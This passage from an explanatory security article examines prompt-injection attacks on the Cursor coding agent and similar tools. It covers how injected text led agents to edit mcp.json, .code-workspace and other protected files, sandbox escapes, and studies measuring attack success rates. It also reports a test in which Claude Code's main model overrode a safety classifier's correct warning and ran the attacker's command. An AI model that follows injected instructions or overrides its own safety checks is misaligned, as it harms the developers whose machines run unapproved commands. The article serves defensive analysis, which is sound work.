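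Changing mcp.json may no longer have been enough to run a command. Check Point had found that from version 1.3 a changed entry needed the user's approval. If that check also covered entries written this way, the attacker's command would not have run until the user approved it. Lakera writes only that the flaw could lead to remote code execution "in some cases", and describes no demonstration like Abu's. But the same trick gave access to other protected files, such as .vscode/tasks.json, which lists commands for building a project. Cursor rated this flaw as it had rated CurXecute, except that it now marked user action as required, which lowers the calculated score from 8.5 to 8.0. NVD again gave 9.8.

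Version 1.7 also fixed CVE-2025-61590, which involved a file that Cursor had not protected. Editors built on Visual Studio Code can open several folders at once and keep the settings for them in a file whose name ends in .code-workspace. This file can hold the same kind of settings as .vscode/settings.json, which Cursor had protected after CVE-2025-54130. According to GCVE's *Cursor is vulnerable to RCE via .code-workspace files using Prompt Injection* (2025), injected text could lead the agent to write to the workspace file and so bypass that fix. Cursor's August rule may have missed this file because it covered dotfiles, and a name like untitled.code-workspace doesn't begin with a dot.

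An attacker can get around a list of protected filenames if it omits even one file that can make a program run, or one of the names the operating system accepts for that file. Cursor inherited many such files from Visual Studio Code, and new features can add more.

Lakera concludes that protections should consider the intent behind an edit as well as the file's name. But Cursor fixed Gustafson's flaw by improving how it compares file names, and judging intent would probably require another model, which an attacker could also try to deceive. A check before a new program starts, which was missing in CurXecute, needs neither a complete list of names nor a judgement of intent.

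### Cursor's current controls

Cursor later added a sandbox, which restricts the terminal commands that the agent runs. A command in the sandbox can work on the project, but it can't change protected settings files, write freely elsewhere on the computer or contact arbitrary internet addresses. Even so, GCVE's *Cursor sandbox escape via Git hooks* (2026) reports that prompt injection could lead to commands running outside the sandbox until version 2.5, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-50548* (2026) reports a separate flaw that allowed the same until version 3.0.

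CISA recorded no exploitation of the two flaws fixed in Cursor 1.7 or the one fixed in 2.5, but it assessed each flaw within hours of the CVE record's publication.

As well as approval for changes to configuration files, Cursor requires the user's approval for every MCP connection, according to its security documentation from September 2026. How often Cursor asks about other actions depends on the run mode. Cursor's *Run Modes*, a documentation page from November, describes three:

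| Mode | What the agent can do without asking |
|---|---|
| Auto-review | Run actions on the user's allowlist, run other terminal commands in the sandbox where possible, and take any further action that a classifier accepts |
| Allowlist | Run actions on the allowlist and, if the user has turned on the sandbox, supported terminal commands inside it |
| Run Everything | Run every tool call, with no sandbox or classifier |

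Auto-review has been the recommended default since 29 May 2026. It uses a small model to classify terminal commands, MCP calls and web requests as safe or unsafe, and Cursor warns that the model can allow unsafe actions and block safe ones. A week before introducing Auto-review, Cursor withdrew "Ask Every Time" for new users, who can still get the same effect by choosing Allowlist and leaving the list empty.

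Cursor calls its run modes "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary". In 2025, it used such terms only for the allowlist. They now also cover the classifier that handles many of the approvals Cursor used to request from the user.

If these controls work as described, Abu's attack would now trigger at least two approval requests. The classifier might let the agent read Slack without asking the user, but the agent would need approval to edit mcp.json. A separate protection covers files outside the workspace, including the copy in the home folder. If the user accepted the edit, Cursor would still have to ask before connecting to the new server.

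The name change on 30 November does not seem to have altered any of this. Cornelißen (2026), in *Cursor wird Grok Build*, reports that the editor and its agent sessions should work as before. The terminal version of Grok Build can also import settings from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, including permissions and MCP servers. Anyone who does this should check the imported servers, since each local one comes with a command to start it.

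### Similar flaws in other tools

Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, had a closely related flaw in the summer of 2025 (CVE-2025-53773). Injected text could lead Copilot's agent to change a setting so that its actions no longer needed approval, and then to run commands itself. In the CurXecute attack, the editor ran the command. Both products let the agent write to a file that determined what it was allowed to do.

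Flaws in approval have continued to appear. In *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*, Mascellino (2026) reported in July that the security company Wiz had found a way to bypass approval in six products. The method relied on symbolic links, which are files that redirect to other files. Symbolic links let one file have more than one name, as capital letters did in Cursor, so a program has to check where a path leads before deciding whether to allow an edit.

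In August 2026, *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (Mascellino, 2026) described a flaw that let a project run commands in Cursor before the editor checked whether the user trusted the project. Cursor fixed the flaw in three days but closed the report as "informative", a label companies usually give to reports they don't count as vulnerabilities.

Claude Code now has controls much like Cursor's. According to Anthropic, sessions in the terminal and in Visual Studio Code start in an "auto mode", in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. In manual mode, the agent starts with read-only access and asks before editing files or running most commands. Claude Code asks separately for approval of MCP servers listed in a project. Its sandbox for terminal commands is off by default, and without it a command the user approves can write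 anywhere the user can. Anthropic warns that "no system is completely immune to all attacks".

Some MCP products have lacked the same approval step in cases where no language model was deceived. He, Patel and Wang (2026), in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, searched the CVE list for records from January 2025 to February 2026 and found 119 that mentioned MCP. Most used the abbreviation for something else. Removing those and other unsuitable records left 24 vulnerabilities, of which 21 (87.5%) were rated critical or high. In 18 of the 24, the main problem was that a program passed on input without checking it properly, a mistake that programmers knew how to avoid long before MCP.

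One of the 24 closely resembles CurXecute. Dive, a desktop program that manages MCP servers, let a specially written web link add a new server without properly asking the user. Dive's developers fixed this by requiring clearer confirmation. CurXecute itself is not in the dataset, although its CVE record mentions MCP, so 24 undercounts the security problems connected with the protocol.

### How often do agents follow injected text?

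Abu's demonstration gave no success rate, but later studies have measured similar attacks. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) tested Copilot and Cursor 1.2.2, a version that still had the CurXecute flaw. The researchers put malicious instructions in a file of coding rules, gave the agent an ordinary programming task and recorded the commands it ran. Between 41% and 84% of the attacks succeeded across 314 payloads. These figures probably overstate the risk from a Slack message, because an agent is supposed to follow a project's coding rules.

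In *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*, Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025) set up a malicious MCP server and connected six coding agents to it. They asked each agent to write a maze game and counted how often it tried to run a command the server supplied. Cursor 1.7.39 with GPT-5 did so in 90% of up to ten attempts. An attacker who runs the server has more influence than one who can only post in Slack, so this figure isn't a success rate for CurXecute either.

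The study's 2026 revision added newer versions of the agents and models. Some results help separate the effect of the model from that of the program around it. Cline, in the last row, is another coding agent.

| Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor 1.7.39 | 100% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Cursor 3.3.30 | 20% | 0% | 30% |
| Cline 3.82.0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

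With Sonnet 4.5, the attack's success rate fell from 100% in the earlier version of Cursor to 20% in the later one. Xie and colleagues credit a change in Cursor, which now gives the model only the names of outside tools at first, so the attacker's description of a tool doesn't automatically enter the prompt. They call this kind of separation the decisive defence. In Cline, replacing Sonnet 4.5 with 4.6 stopped the attack without any change to the agent, which suggests that the model can matter just as much.

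Ten attempts are too few to show that an attack never works. An attack that succeeds a quarter of the time still has about a 6% chance of failing ten times in a row. Sonnet 4.6 did less well in *Beyond the Payload* (2026), in which researchers hid instructions in a project's test file and asked agents to run the tests. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 followed the hidden instructions in 12.5% of runs. GPT-5.4 followed them in 51.3% of runs in OpenAI's agent Codex but in only 11.8% in another agent, OpenCode, which again shows how much the program around the model matters.

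The largest of these tests was a public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 participants made 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models, in coding and other tasks. About 3% succeeded, and no model resisted all of them. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A low rate per attempt offers limited protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be:

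```text
1 − (1 − 0.005)^100 = 0.394, or about 39%
```

Real attempts are not independent, and in the Slack attack each one happens only when the user asks the agent to read the channel. An attacker could still post the same message in many places and wait for one agent to follow it.

### Is the weakness "intrinsic" to agents?

These measurements support part of Aim's claim. Models from several companies followed injected instructions, inside different products, a year or more after researchers made the problem widely known. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* goes as far as Aim, calling prompt injection a "fundamental architectural flaw" in coding assistants. But the rates vary widely with the model and the program, so even if the weakness is "intrinsic", some agents are easier to deceive than others. The newest models in these tests were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus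 4.7, and later ones may resist better.

The claim is much weaker as an explanation of why a command ran on the developer's computer. Cursor started a program that the user had never approved, and ordinary code can prevent that. An approval check doesn't process the Slack message, so nothing in the message can make it skip the request for approval. Dive had a similar gap that didn't involve prompt injection, and its developers closed it by adding a confirmation request.

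Both views are right about different parts of the attack. Nobody has shown how to stop a model from ever following a stranger's text, but a developer can decide which actions the model's output can trigger on its own. Approval checks have limits, though. Cursor's agent can change source code without approval because that is its job. If injected text leads it to add harmful code to a project and the user then runs the project's tests, the harmful code may run with the user's consent. Aim's argument is strongest here, because an approval check can't distinguish a good code change from a bad one.

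Lakera, like Aim, sells products that protect AI systems, so both companies have a commercial interest in the problem. Their reports of specific flaws are reliable because Cursor confirmed and fixed the flaws. Their broader conclusions deserve more caution, and the independent measurements are better evidence on those questions.

### Which defences would have stopped the attack?

CurXecute worked only if the model followed the injected message, its edit reached the disk and a command started without confirmation. Most practical defences block one of these steps.

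| Defence | Effect on the attack | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting fewer services that carry outsiders' text | The model never reads the message | The agent can't use information that the programmer wants it to have |
| Settings files that the agent cannot write | The attacker's entry never reaches mcp.json | Users have to add servers and change permissions themselves |
| Approval before a new server starts | The command doesn't run unless the user agrees | An extra question, which users may answer without reading |
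| Running the whole editor in an isolated machine | The command runs but can reach much less | Setup work, and less convenient access to files and credentials |

Disconnecting a service from the agent is the most reliable defence against attacks through that service, but it's hard to do for every source of outside text. A developer who disconnects Slack will probably still ask the agent to read bug reports, web pages and other people's code. Disconnecting makes most sense for services that the agent rarely needs or that accept messages from anyone.

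Blocking the agent from changing its own settings would have stopped both CurXecute and the Copilot flaw, but Cursor has not done this. *Run Modes* suggests that users ask the agent to edit permissions.json, a file of plain-English instructions about which actions Auto-review should allow or block. This is convenient, but the approval request for configuration files then has to stop an injected message from changing those instructions too. Companies can avoid the problem by setting the instructions in Cursor's online dashboard, which makes Cursor ignore the local files.

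Asking for approval before running a command protects users only if they pay attention. A programmer who sees dozens of requests a day, nearly all of them harmless, soon gets used to clicking "yes". Anthropic calls this "prompt fatigue" and lets users exempt safe commands that they run often. Using a classifier for routine decisions further reduces the number of requests, but the classifier can be wrong, and the agent may override it. In one of the tests by Xie and colleagues, a second model in Claude Code correctly marked the attacker's command as unsafe, but the main model treated the warning as a false alarm and ran the command. Cursor's documentation describes a safer arrangement, in which the user decides when the two disagree.

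Approval fatigue is less of a problem for new MCP servers, because most people add one only occasionally. A request that appears a few times a year and shows the full command is more likely to be read than one that appears with every tool call. Requiring this approval was also the least restrictive effective defence against CurXecute, since it would have left the agent free to do everything else.

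Isolation helps when other defences fail, but only if it covers the program that starts the harmful command. Cursor says its sandbox restricts the agent's terminal commands. In Abu's attack, the editor itself started the command as an MCP server, so such a sandbox might not have contained it. Running the whole editor in a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own files) would have kept the command away from the rest of the laptop. It would not have protected the project's source code or any credentials copied into the virtual machine, and many developers need both there to work.
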